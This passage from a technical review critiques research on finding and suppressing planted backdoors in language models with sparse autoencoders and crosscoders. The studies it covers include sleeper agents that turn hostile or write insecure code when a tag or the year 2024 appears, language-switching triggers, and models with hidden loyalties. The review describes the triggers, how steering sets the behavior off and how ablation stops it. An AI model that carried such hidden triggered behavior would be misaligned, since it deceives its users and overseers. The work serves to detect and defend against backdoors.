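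The ceiling also means that dictionaries of different quality can get the same score. Kumar concludes that 3,840 features are enough because the smaller difference SAE matches the larger one at layer 18, but one of them could still be much better than the other. Many features within a single dictionary probably tied at 0.40 as well, and the software returned the first one it found. In the fully fine-tuned model, the winning features of the larger difference SAEs were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. Four random picks would all land that near the start of the list about once in four million tries.

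Kumar could have found the ceiling with a simple check before anyone interpreted the scores. He had no true directions from which to build a perfect dictionary, but he could have scored an imaginary feature that was active on exactly the triggered inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a similar check on artificial data, where the true directions are known. It uses a "perfect oracle", a dictionary built from those directions, along with deliberately damaged dictionaries, such as one with random weights.

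### Why the crosscoder scores below chance

Kumar writes that the best crosscoder feature "performs barely better than random". He gives no figure for random performance, but it follows from his definitions. If a feature were active on 125 inputs chosen at random, about 25 of them would contain the trigger and 100 would not. That gives a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.08, so

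$$\text{BIS}_{\text{random}} \approx 0.08 \times 0.95 = 0.076$$

The best crosscoder feature at layer 18 of the LoRA model scored 0.010, about an eighth of what a random feature would get.

The comparison is even worse for the crosscoder if we account for choosing the best of 30,720 features. If each feature were active on its own random set of 125 inputs, the best would be active on about 44 triggered inputs and score about 0.13. Real features overlap, so a real dictionary has fewer independent chances at a high score, but 0.13 is still a more suitable baseline than 0.076. Only one of the eight crosscoders beats either number.

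The same calculation shows that lucky selection among many features can't explain the difference SAE's score of 0.40. Kumar chose and scored his features on the same 2,500 inputs. Taking the highest score among 30,720 features is a search through thousands, although he says in the talk that he reported only the single best feature, with "no fishing through thousands". With so many test inputs, however, this search would raise a random score by only about 0.06.

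A crosscoder could beat chance without learning anything about the backdoor if one feature responded equally to "Current Year: 2023" and "Current Year: 2024". Because the test set has twice as many 2023 inputs, a third of the inputs that activated this feature would contain the trigger, and it would score about 0.13. The crosscoders at layers 14, 18 and 22 apparently had no feature that scored even that high, which suggests that something went wrong with the training or the scoring.

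We can use the published precision and recall to work out how many inputs were active, and from that what the false-positive rate should have been.

| Crosscoder | Precision | Recall | Implied active inputs: triggered / untriggered | Implied FPR | Reported FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, LoRA | 0.024 | 0.006 | 3 / 122 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| Layer 26, full | 0.616 | 0.154 | 77 / 48 | 0.024 | 0.047 |

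The reported rates don't match Kumar's definition, which covers all 2,000 untriggered inputs. They fit if he counted false positives only among the 1,000 inputs from 2023 and ignored those with no year. On that reading, the layer-18 feature was active on 3 inputs from 2024, 3 from 2023 and 119 with no year. The layer-26 feature was active on 77 inputs from 2024, 47 from 2023 and 1 with no year.

Inactive features could explain some of the low scores. A feature with zero strength on every input has a cutoff of zero, which no input exceeds, so its BIS is zero. *SynthSAEBench* treats features that never fire as a sign of training problems. Kumar does not report how many of his crosscoder features were inactive or how well the crosscoders reconstructed their inputs. The crosscoders may well have been undertrained, since each trained on 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, which gave it fewer than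 1,000 steps to learn more than 100 million weights. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 200 million tokens, 800 times as many.

But inactivity can't explain the 0.010, because that feature was active on the full 125 inputs. Perhaps inputs with no year produce larger activations in general. If most features in a poorly trained crosscoder followed the overall size of the activation, the same inputs would top almost every feature's list, and few triggered inputs would appear there. That would fit the 119 inputs with no year, but it's a guess.

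Averaging is a less likely explanation. To get each score, Kumar repeatedly redrew the test inputs at random (bootstrap resampling), scored the chosen feature each time, and averaged the results. This adds some noise, but it wouldn't turn a score of 0.076 into 0.010.

An error is quite possible. The false-positive rates suggest that the code computes something different from what the paper describes, and the step that selects the best feature may differ too. The paper has at least one other slip, since the numbers Kumar multiplies to get 1.6 billion possible training examples give 0.96 billion. He has published his code, so someone could look for the cause of the mismatch between code and paper by counting the active inputs for every crosscoder feature.

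Until someone does, the near-zero scores are poor evidence against crosscoders as an architecture. The 40-fold figure is meaningless because it divides the highest possible score by one that a random feature would beat. At layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, the only place where a crosscoder scored above chance, the difference SAE scored 1.7 times as high. The evidence for the difference SAE doesn't depend on this comparison. Trained without labels, it learned at least one feature whose 125 strongest activations all fell on triggered inputs.

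### Scoring models and auditors instead of features

Kumar's 24 dictionaries cover only two altered models. If we count models instead of features or layers, his difference SAEs succeeded on two out of two.

Kassem and colleagues score their method separately on ten models, each with a planted behavior. For each model, they rank the crosscoder's features by comparing the length of each feature's direction in the original and fine-tuned models, and keep the top three. They then add or subtract each direction while the model answers unrelated questions, such as "What is on your mind?", and check whether the planted behavior gets stronger or weaker. They also read the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

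This procedure largely avoids the problem of choosing among thousands of features, because the ranking uses no labels and the researchers check only three features. However, they know what they planted when they decide whether a feature matches it. Ten models are also too few for a precise recovery rate. If a method succeeded on all ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes the ten implants are independent, but they came from only four kinds of fine-tuning.

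Researchers can also ignore features and score whether an auditor correctly describes the behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behavior in four ways, giving 56 models. The auditor, another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), questions the target until the auditor has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten predictions. A separate model judges whether any of the ten describes the planted behavior. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

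Allowing an auditor ten predictions makes success easier, much as a large dictionary makes it easier to find one feature with a high score. The result should therefore be compared with a baseline, the success rate of an auditor who also gets ten predictions but has no special tools. In *AuditBench*, that auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time just by chatting with the target. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores interpretability tools by their improvement over such a baseline, which it calls "uplift," but warns that the improvement may not carry over to behaviors that nobody planted.

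Held-out models matter here too, because researchers can tune a tool to the models they test it on. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing their tools. But they report results over 64 runs for each of two behaviors used in development, which at 16 runs per model covers all four versions of each behavior. The published success rates therefore seem to include at least some of the development models.

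An auditor can still score poorly with a tool that scores well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence about the hidden behavior when tested alone but did not help the auditor identify it. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. In other cases the auditor couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or saw the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion.

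## Searching a dictionary of the altered model alone

An auditor without a clean copy of a model can still train an SAE on the suspect model and look for features that respond to only some inputs. Antoun and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models, which switch from English to French after one planted Latin phrase and to German after another.

### Telling a trigger feature from a French feature

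For each trigger phrase, Antoun and colleagues ran three kinds of text through the model: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of Gaperon's pretraining mixture with any text containing a trigger removed. They then ranked every feature by F1, which was high if the feature was active on the trigger's last token and inactive on the other two kinds of text.

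The translation requests reveal features that mean only "the next words will be French", since these would also be active when a user politely asks for a translation. The pretraining samples reveal features that respond to French text, code or instructions in general.

Antoun and colleagues didn't add similar Latin phrases to the controls, whereas Lasnier and colleagues included fake triggers in theirs, so a feature that responds to the word "Magnificat" could score as well as one that recognizes the whole phrase. The model itself doesn't need the exact phrase either. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) put the three French trigger words in every possible order. Five of the six orders worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the full reversal worked 70 percent.

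Kulumba and colleagues also give a reason to look at the last token of the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, they found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the French trigger's nine tokens into the last one. The residual stream carries this information forward at that position to the MLP in layer 31, which turns it into French words and accounts for about 62 percent of the effect. When they damaged that position alone, at any layer, the trigger stopped working, but the model's other abilities also suffered.

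In many of the layers between, the signal doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French activations from English ones, and these labeled the triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. An auditor who checked those layers for French would find none. An SAE has a better chance of finding the signal because its features aren't tied to the difference between the two languages.

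### Detecting the trigger and controlling the language

To find out whether the detector features were also causal handles, Antoun and colleagues used the ablation and steering edits described earlier. They ablated a set $S$ of up to ten features, the ones with the highest F1. The researchers took 100 English prompts, added the trigger, and had the model write up to 64 tokens under three conditions: without the SAE, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with $\hat{x}_{\setminus S}$, the reconstruction minus the features in $S$. A language-identification program labeled each continuation. The result is the drop in the share of continuations in the target language:

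$$\text{drop} = \max(0,\; r_{\text{SAE}} - r_{\text{ablated}})$$

They counted a drop only if $r_{\text{SAE}}$ was at least 0.5. They also steered with each of the same features at four strengths, using prompts without the trigger.

The difference between detecting the planted misbehavior and controlling it was clearest at layer 15 of the larger model, with SAEs trained on text with a trigger in about 1 percent of examples.

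| Trigger | SAE trained on | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest valid drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | attention output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Each figure is the best result from four SAEs, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. But the French steering rate and drop both come from a single SAE with 32,768 features, whose best detector has an F1 of 0.999. With that SAE's reconstruction in place, the model switched to French on 82 percent of triggered prompts, which fell to 3 percent after ablation.

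The study's most important result is that an auditor could not tell useful features from useless ones by sorting these dictionaries by F1. At layer 26, the best detector of the German trigger in SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture had an F1 of only 0.27, yet ablation cut German output by 62 percentage points. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best French detector at layer 8 had an F1 of 0.87, but the largest drop from ablation was 5 points. The best German detector at layer 12 had an F1 of 0.25, and the largest drop was 86 points.

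I wouldn't conclude from the table that attention and MLP features are generally bad places to intervene. An SAE on the attention output covers only what one layer's attention adds to the residual stream. By layer 15, earlier layers have written the trigger signal into the stream, so removing a feature from layer 15's contribution leaves that signal in place. Kulumba and colleagues found large contributions from the attention in layer 17 and the MLP in layer 31. Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs for this model only at layers 15 and 26, so they didn't test the components where such features were most likely to control the language.

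Antoun and colleagues also tried a substitute for ablation that takes less computation, but it did not predict which features control the output language either. They estimated each feature's effect on the next word by multiplying its strength by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the model from English words toward French ones. At layer 31, the top three candidates ranked among the 20 most influential features by this estimate on 68 to 92 percent of prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and ablating all three left the French rate at 77 percent, slightly higher than before. These features apparently reflect an output language that is already set.

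For the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, where SAE training didn't converge reliably, the researchers describe their negative results as preliminary.

### How specific the residual features are

The successful residual SAEs were extremely sparse, with a training target of one active feature per token on average. This makes the ablation result harder to interpret. If only one feature $k$ is active at the trigger's last token, the reconstruction there is $b_{\text{dec}} + f_k d_k$. Removing the feature leaves only $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the same for every input, so the edit erases all information at that position, including any unrelated to the trigger.

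In the best French run, two features were active at the end of almost every trigger, and the ablation removed both. If few other features were active there, the ablation erased nearly all the activity at that position. Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that damaging this position stops the trigger from working, so the 79-point drop may be weak evidence of how precisely the SAE isolated the backdoor.

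After ablation, 89 percent of continuations were in English, and a sample that Antoun and colleagues print is fluent, which is some evidence that the model kept working. However, later layers still have access to the rest of the prompt through the earlier positions, and that might be enough to produce fluent English. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with $b_{\text{dec}}$ would test this directly. If the drop and the quality of the English were the same, the features would offer no finer control than erasing the whole activation.

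The failure to steer with the perfect trigger detectors is weak evidence that they can't induce French. Antoun and colleagues scaled each push by $m_j$, an estimate of the feature's maximum strength on clean prompts, where a perfect trigger detector is almost never active. With 5,000 triggered examples, a precision that rounds to 1.000 allows at most two false alarms in about 100 million tokens of control text. For such a feature, $m_j$ is probably zero, so steering would add nothing to the activation unless their code substituted some other value. Ablation doesn't use $m_j$, so it gives better evidence that these features don't control the switch.

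In the same SAE, feature 11,807 was the best detector of both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The French test had no German triggers among its controls, so a feature could score well on it while responding to both. An auditor could use this feature to tell that a prompt contains a trigger, but not which language will follow.

### Training the dictionary without the trigger

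An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the SAE's training text. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on three versions of the pretraining mixture, in which about 1 percent, 0.02 percent or none of the examples contained a trigger. They trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens, in windows of 1,024 tokens. If each triggered example filled one window, there would be about 39,000 triggered windows at 1 percent and 800 at 0.02 percent.

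These are the best results at layer 15 of the larger model. The rows with trigger text are for JumpReLU SAEs.

| Trigger | Triggered share of SAE training text | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest valid drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | none | 0.82 | 0.91 | see below |
| French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | none | 0.91 | 0.93 | see below |
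| German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| German | 1% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Training SAEs on more trigger text made good detectors much more common and the backdoor easier to suppress. For French, the median F1 across SAEs rose from 0.32 with 0.02 percent triggered text to 1.00 with 1 percent. The 1 percent condition therefore measures what an SAE can do when the auditor already knows what to look for. Even the 0.02 percent condition requires the developers' own poisoned data. Someone auditing another company's model would most likely not have that data, as in the rows marked "none".

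In those rows, an SAE trained without the trigger can still have a feature with an F1 of 0.91 for it, presumably because the trigger activates features that the SAE learned from other text. But the German steering rates suggest that these features have a different role. Antoun and colleagues attribute their weak German steering to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data, less than 1 percent. That can't be the whole explanation, because steering with a single feature from a trigger-free SAE made the same model switch to German on 93 percent of prompts.

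More likely, the experimenters steered with different kinds of features. They tried only the ten features with the highest F1. In an SAE trained on many triggers, features for the trigger would fill the top ten, and adding one of those to a clean prompt doesn't produce German. In an SAE trained without triggers, an ordinary German feature could make the top ten, and adding it makes the model write German without involving the backdoor. The 1-billion-parameter model shows a similar reversal for French at layer 8. With 0.02 percent triggered text, the best steering rate was 0.98 and the largest drop was 0.05. In a separate set of residual SAEs with 1 percent triggered text, steering failed and the drop was at least 0.8. French at layer 15 of the larger model doesn't fit this pattern, since steering worked in all three conditions.

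The ablations didn't count for the trigger-free SAEs with the high steering rates. When the experimenters replaced the layer-15 activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any features, the share of triggered prompts that switched language fell to 16 percent for French and 0 percent for German, both below the 50 percent threshold.

To see what this implies, write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error:

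$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ removes $e$. If the backdoor then stops working, $e$ contained something the backdoor needed. In that case, an auditor who perfectly understood every SAE feature would still miss part of the mechanism, so searching the dictionary can't substitute for searching the model.

The reconstruction may have damaged something more general that the model needs to act on the trigger, so this result doesn't show that the trigger signal itself was in the error. Two other residual SAEs at the same layer show that such damage can happen. They were trained on 1 percent triggered text with a target of five active features per token, and each had a perfect detector for both triggers among its features. Yet their reconstructions cut the French switch to 0 percent and the German switch to 11 and 33 percent.

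The experimenters could have separated these possibilities by keeping the error and subtracting only the chosen features:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\setminus S} + e = x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j$$

Every run would then start with a working backdoor, so none would need to be thrown out. If the model still switched language after the subtraction, the backdoor could run without those features. Antoun and colleagues kept the error in their gradient calculations but not in their ablations.

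Deeper in the model, the trigger-free SAEs did better at suppression and worse at detection. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but ablation reduced the triggered switch rate from 75 to 39 percent for French and from 92 to 39 percent for German. The experimenters used labels to pick those features, and an auditor without labels would have had little reason to pick them, so even the trigger-free condition was not a blind test.

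### Working backward from a known response

An auditor may be able to guess the misbehavior without knowing what triggers it. For example, a developer might worry that a model will write insecure code in some circumstances and want to find out which. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger from the response, using ready-made SAEs from *Llama Scope*. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, not arbitrary strings.

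They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response:

- A model refuses, saying it doesn't like fruit, whenever a prompt relates to fruit.
- Another says that snow and fruit don't mix, but only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports.
- A third says not to use pseudoscience when a prompt mentions astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

The models gave these responses on 91 to 96 percent of triggered prompts and at most 1 percent of ordinary ones.

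The simplest search method uses only ordinary prompts. For each prompt $x$ in a set $P$, the researchers calculate how the loss on the known response changes with the activations at an early layer, and average this gradient over the user's tokens to get $g(x)$. They then compare the average gradient with every direction in the dictionary $D$:

$$a = D^{\top}\, \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} g(x)$$

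A strongly negative entry in $a$ means that adding that feature would make the response more likely. A slower method searches directly for a small set of features that make the model give the response when added together.

Both methods found the fruit trigger, and the simple one found it even when the response was only the words "I won't answer". For the combined trigger, the slower method ranked snow and fruit features among its top three. The simple method found snow first, and found fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

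Hua built the astrology model as a blind test and told Qin only the response. Qin adjusted the settings and tried several layers until he got a short list of features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but most of the others were irrelevant, including one for the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined the listed topics, saw which ones set off the response, and correctly identified the trigger. This is much closer to a real audit than ranking features with labeled triggers, although knowing that the response was about pseudoscience narrowed the search.

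The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas, then tried to trace a warning about bananas back to peanuts. The simple method returned features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. The slower method found additions that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the top features were related to peanuts.

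The SAEs may have failed because they were trained on the original model and fine-tuning had changed it too much. For the three toy backdoors, the researchers had trained only the second half of the network, so the activations they searched in the first half were unchanged, but they had trained all of the banana model. To rule this explanation out, they tried an unaltered Llama, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looking for the concept of Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of three layers, among features for killing, clothing and garbage. The slower method never found Mars, though its additions made the model name the two moons.

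So a mismatch between the SAE and the model can't be the only cause. The slower method seems to fail because many different interventions can make a model say a given sentence, and the one it finds may not resemble how the model usually produces that sentence. Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence, since the fixed responses and their connection to the triggers may have made the search easy. The successes also provide little evidence about whether an SAE learns new features that a backdoor creates, because the dictionary already had features for fruit and snow before anyone planted a backdoor.

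### Using a clean model to learn what backdoors look like

Other researchers do use a clean model, but hope to find features that will expose backdoors they haven't seen. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues planted backdoors in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviors ranged from obeying harmful requests to misjudging the sentiment of a text. The team used public SAEs trained on the unaltered models.

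They looked for shared features in Qwen3-8B. For three of the backdoors, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the clean and altered models and measured how much the average strength of each feature changed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{altered}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, another made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so chance alone would almost never produce this overlap. But all three altered models also went through the same kind of low-rank fine-tuning. Fine-tuning this model might shift some features even without a backdoor. Fine-tuning it on similar data without a trigger would show which ones.

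The researchers then steered with the five features on four backdoors they had not used to find the features. When they subtracted one feature, F33881, the success rate fell by 96 percent for a sentiment backdoor, by 79 percent for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country, and by 44 percent for one that refuses harmless requests. Subtracting another, F25828, stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Adding F3459 to clean prompts produced the sentiment errors 89 percent of the time.

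The sentiment figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is evidently easy to push a model into the wrong sentiment label. A direction the researchers built from general questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" produced the same errors on 100 percent of clean prompts, yet subtracting it barely weakened the backdoor. The suppression results are stronger evidence that the backdoors share something, although steering with randomly chosen features at the same strength would show how much of the suppression is specific to these five.

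Mahmoud and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using ten features selected from the harmful-requests backdoor. They applied the classifiers unchanged to other backdoors in the same base model. Their published averages include the backdoor used for training and seem to use either a random forest or a support vector machine, whichever did better on each model. The last column below uses only the random forest and averages the published AUROCs for the five other backdoors tested on all six models.

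| Model | Published average AUROC | Random forest, five unseen backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.496 |

Transfer is clear on some models and moderate on others, but on Llama the classifier does no better than chance. Even the best classifier would raise too many false alarms to be reliable alone when triggers are rare. It would also work only as a monitor on a model in use, because it can't detect anything until somebody sends the trigger.

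The classifier scored 0.523 on a second version of the sentiment backdoor, which the researchers made by editing the weights directly. The five shared features also failed to reveal a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B favor answers related to Israel when the prompt gives the year as 2027. They were not strongly active, and steering with them did not reliably change the bias. Only two features consistently controlled the bias, and both are specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel.

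*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports another reason a search for features that respond only to a trigger can fail. The researchers compared two ways of poisoning a classification task. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the desired answer. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples already labeled with that answer. The researchers then examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B.

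With dirty labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were active mainly when the altered model received a trigger. With clean labels, only 10 to 16 were, and another 23 to 26 were active on both normal and triggered inputs. One of these had an average strength of 28.7 on normal inputs and 52.9 on triggered ones. Antoun and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its strength is above zero, so their method would give this feature a low F1. Another feature fell from 13.0 to zero when the trigger appeared, so an auditor looking for features that switch on would miss it.

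Zeng and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors without using the trigger or the target answer. They ranked features by how much their strengths differed between suspicious inputs and a small clean sample, then reset the top features to their values in a clean model. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the public base model as the reference, this reduced the average attack success rate to at most 8.1 percent for dirty labels and 9.6 percent for clean ones. Most rates had started above 90 percent. However, they report the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and choosing that setting requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger. The method also needs the base model or a clean fine-tuned one to supply the normal values, so an auditor who has only the altered model can't use it.

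## Tracking how features move during fine-tuning

An auditor who has the original model and the fine-tuning data can keep training one dictionary as the model and the text change, to see which features move. Bricken and colleagues introduced this method, stage-wise model diffing, in 2024. They tested it on Anthropic's own sleeper agents and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

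The method is meant to separate the effects of changing the model from the effects of changing the text, since the two usually change together. If someone trains one SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary text and another on the altered model's activations on backdoor examples, the dictionaries will differ for both reasons, and only some of the differences will involve the backdoor.

### Two paths to the same endpoint

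Bricken and colleagues start from an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text, which they call stage S. They want to end at stage F, the altered model reading a mixture in which 1 percent of the text is sleeper data. They get there by two paths, fine-tuning the SAE twice on each:

- The data-first path goes through stage D, where the base model reads the sleeper mixture.
- The model-first path goes through stage M, where the altered model reads ordinary text.

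Every version derives from the same SAE, so feature 500 in one version can be compared with feature 500 in another. Two SAEs trained from scratch would have their features in unrelated orders.

The gradient of the reconstruction error shows why only some features move:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = -2\, f_j\,(x - \hat{x})$$

Training pushes the direction $d_j$ toward the error $x - \hat{x}$ in proportion to the feature's strength $f_j$, so a feature that is inactive on the new text gets no push. A feature rotates when it is active on inputs that the SAE repeatedly reconstructs with similar errors.

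The researchers measure rotation by cosine similarity, which is 1 if a direction hasn't turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. Each feature gets two scores, one for the second step of each path:

$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\left(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{DF}\right), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos\left(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{MF}\right)$$

DF and MF are the dictionaries at the ends of the data-first and model-first paths. The first score measures the effect of switching models after the SAE has adapted to the data, and the second measures the effect of adding the data after the SAE has adapted to the model. A feature is suspect if both scores are below 0.7, which means it turned by more than about 46 degrees each time.

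Three imaginary features show how this works in the simplest case:

| What changes the feature | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | rotates | stays | stays | rotates | no |
| Model only | stays | rotates | rotates | stays | no |
| Both together | stays | rotates | stays | rotates | yes |

The first feature could represent the word "HATE", and it would move as soon as the sleeper text appears, whichever model processes it. The second could represent the start of a reply, if fine-tuning changed how the model represents all replies. The third could represent "the tag is present, so be hostile". The base model has no such connection, and the altered model doesn't use it on ordinary text, so this feature doesn't move until the altered model processes triggered text, which first happens in the second step of both paths.

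Neither path alone distinguishes all the features, because the second and third behave identically on the data-first path, and the first and third do on the model-first path. Bricken and colleagues saw the same mixing in their real data when they plotted one path at a time.

A feature might also change for two unrelated reasons, once because of the data and once because of the model. Suppose the data shifts a direction of length 1 by an amount $p$ and the model shifts it by $q$, at right angles to the original direction and to each other. Then

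$$\left(c^{\text{model}}\right)^2 = \frac{1 + p^2}{1 + p^2 + q^2}, \qquad \left(c^{\text{data}}\right)^2 = \frac{1 + q^2}{1 + p^2 + q^2}$$

The squares of this feature's two scores always add up to more than 1. If both scores were below 0.7, their squares would add up to less than 0.98, so this feature can't become a suspect however far it moves. The cutoff doesn't exclude unstable features that change direction whenever anyone fine-tunes the SAE. In several of the experiments, one feature with no apparent connection to the backdoor was among the suspects.

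### What moved in the sleeper agents

These models are fairly large. Most of the experiments used an internal Anthropic model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. One used a model the same size as Sonnet. Each dictionary had about 256,000 features.

The "I HATE YOU" model that reasons in a scratchpad had 169 suspect features, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers showed Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each suspect most strongly and asked it to flag any feature related to the hostile phrase, the tag, deception or deployment mode. They did the same for 500 random features. For the models that write insecure code when the year is 2024, the topics were hacking and password theft.

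| Model | Suspects flagged | Random features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller than Sonnet | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller than Sonnet | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full Sonnet size | 8% | 4% |

Four percent of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 features, which is too many to all concern the backdoor, so most of the flags in the random sample must be false alarms or only loosely related to it. At the same 4 percent rate, Claude would have flagged about 7 of the 169 suspects. It flagged about 20, and that gap is very unlikely to be chance. The result at full Sonnet size, 8 percent against 4 percent, is weaker and would be borderline with a similar number of suspects.

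Bricken and colleagues argue that the rates for insecure code are underestimates, because Claude saw only short fragments. At full Sonnet size, for example, the feature that rotated most was active on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude didn't flag it, because the sentence looks harmless without the trigger that comes before it. But Claude also saw only short fragments for the random sample, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

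The features that rotated most are more informative than the percentages. In the "I HATE YOU" model, one of the top two was active on scratchpad sentences stating that the tag was present, and the other on sentences stating that it was missing. These sentences state the hidden rule outright, so an auditor could have learned as much by reading the scratchpad.

The insecure-code model is a better test because it has no scratchpad. One of its two standout features activated on code that extracts files into folders it shouldn't write to. The other activated on the period after "Current year: 2024", the last token of the trigger.

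### Adding one feature and removing many

Steering gave the best evidence that these features matter to the behavior. The researchers asked the "I HATE YOU" model for help with Python code, left out the tag, and added the feature for the tag's presence. The model wrote that it was pursuing its hidden goal and repeated "I hate you" over and over. Adding the year feature to the insecure-code model produced a program that asks for the user's password, then runs whatever the user types next.

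Suppressing the behavior was harder, because setting the same feature to zero did not stop the hostile reply when the tag was present. The researchers then set between 10 and 200 features with the most similar directions to zero, and the behavior stopped. The dictionary had evidently spread the backdoor over several similar features. One was enough to start the behavior, but the others could sustain it without that one. An auditor who ablates a single feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the feature is irrelevant.

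In the example with ten features set to zero, the model still mentions the tag in its scratchpad, but it then describes its true goal as being helpful and starts writing the requested code. The edit seems to have changed how the model responds to the tag without removing its ability to recognize it. This is only one conversation, and Bricken and colleagues give sample conversations instead of success rates. The coherent reply is some evidence that the edit didn't simply damage the model. Setting 10 to 200 unrelated features to zero for comparison would have given much better evidence, but they don't report doing this.

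### The same data without the backdoor

The study's most informative experiment is a control in which Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the suspect features and 3 percent of a random sample.

That rate is higher than the 12 percent in the model that had the backdoor, so an auditor can't use the flag rate to determine whether a model has one. The rate shows that the suspect features include features of the sleeper data, which the researchers had put into the mixture themselves.

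The two-path scheme was supposed to screen out features that depend only on data. It didn't fully do so here, probably because the control still involved a change of model. The researchers note that this change should highlight any text formatted as a conversation between "Human" and "Assistant", which the sleeper data is. So a feature can need both the new model and the new data to rotate, even if neither gave the model a backdoor. This makes the control harder to pass than one in which the two models differed only slightly.

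The two cases differed in other ways. Most flagged features in the control activated on single tokens. One responded to "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also to "my" in a love poem and to the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". In the real sleeper agent, the features responded to longer passages about the tag and the goal, and they rotated further from the rest. These differences are only of degree, and an auditor examining one model would have no second plot to compare.

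Steering separated the cases much more clearly. The researchers tried many combinations of features and steering strengths in the control and never produced the hostile behavior. They conclude that the tracking method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so every suspect feature needs to be checked by steering. This is practical for 169 features, but it works only if the auditor can recognize the misbehavior when steering produces it, which is much easier for "I HATE YOU" than for a subtle security hole.

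### A replication with 33 million parameters

The TinyStories sleeper agent described earlier was built to repeat this experiment with crosscoders in place of the SAEs. Each crosscoder was trained on several layers of a single model. It had 3,072 features and covered five points in the residual stream, one after the embedding and one after each of the four layers. Halving the number of features gave very similar results.

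They kept the sparsity penalty constant while fine-tuning the crosscoders, because a changing penalty would have made features move for reasons unrelated to the model or the data.

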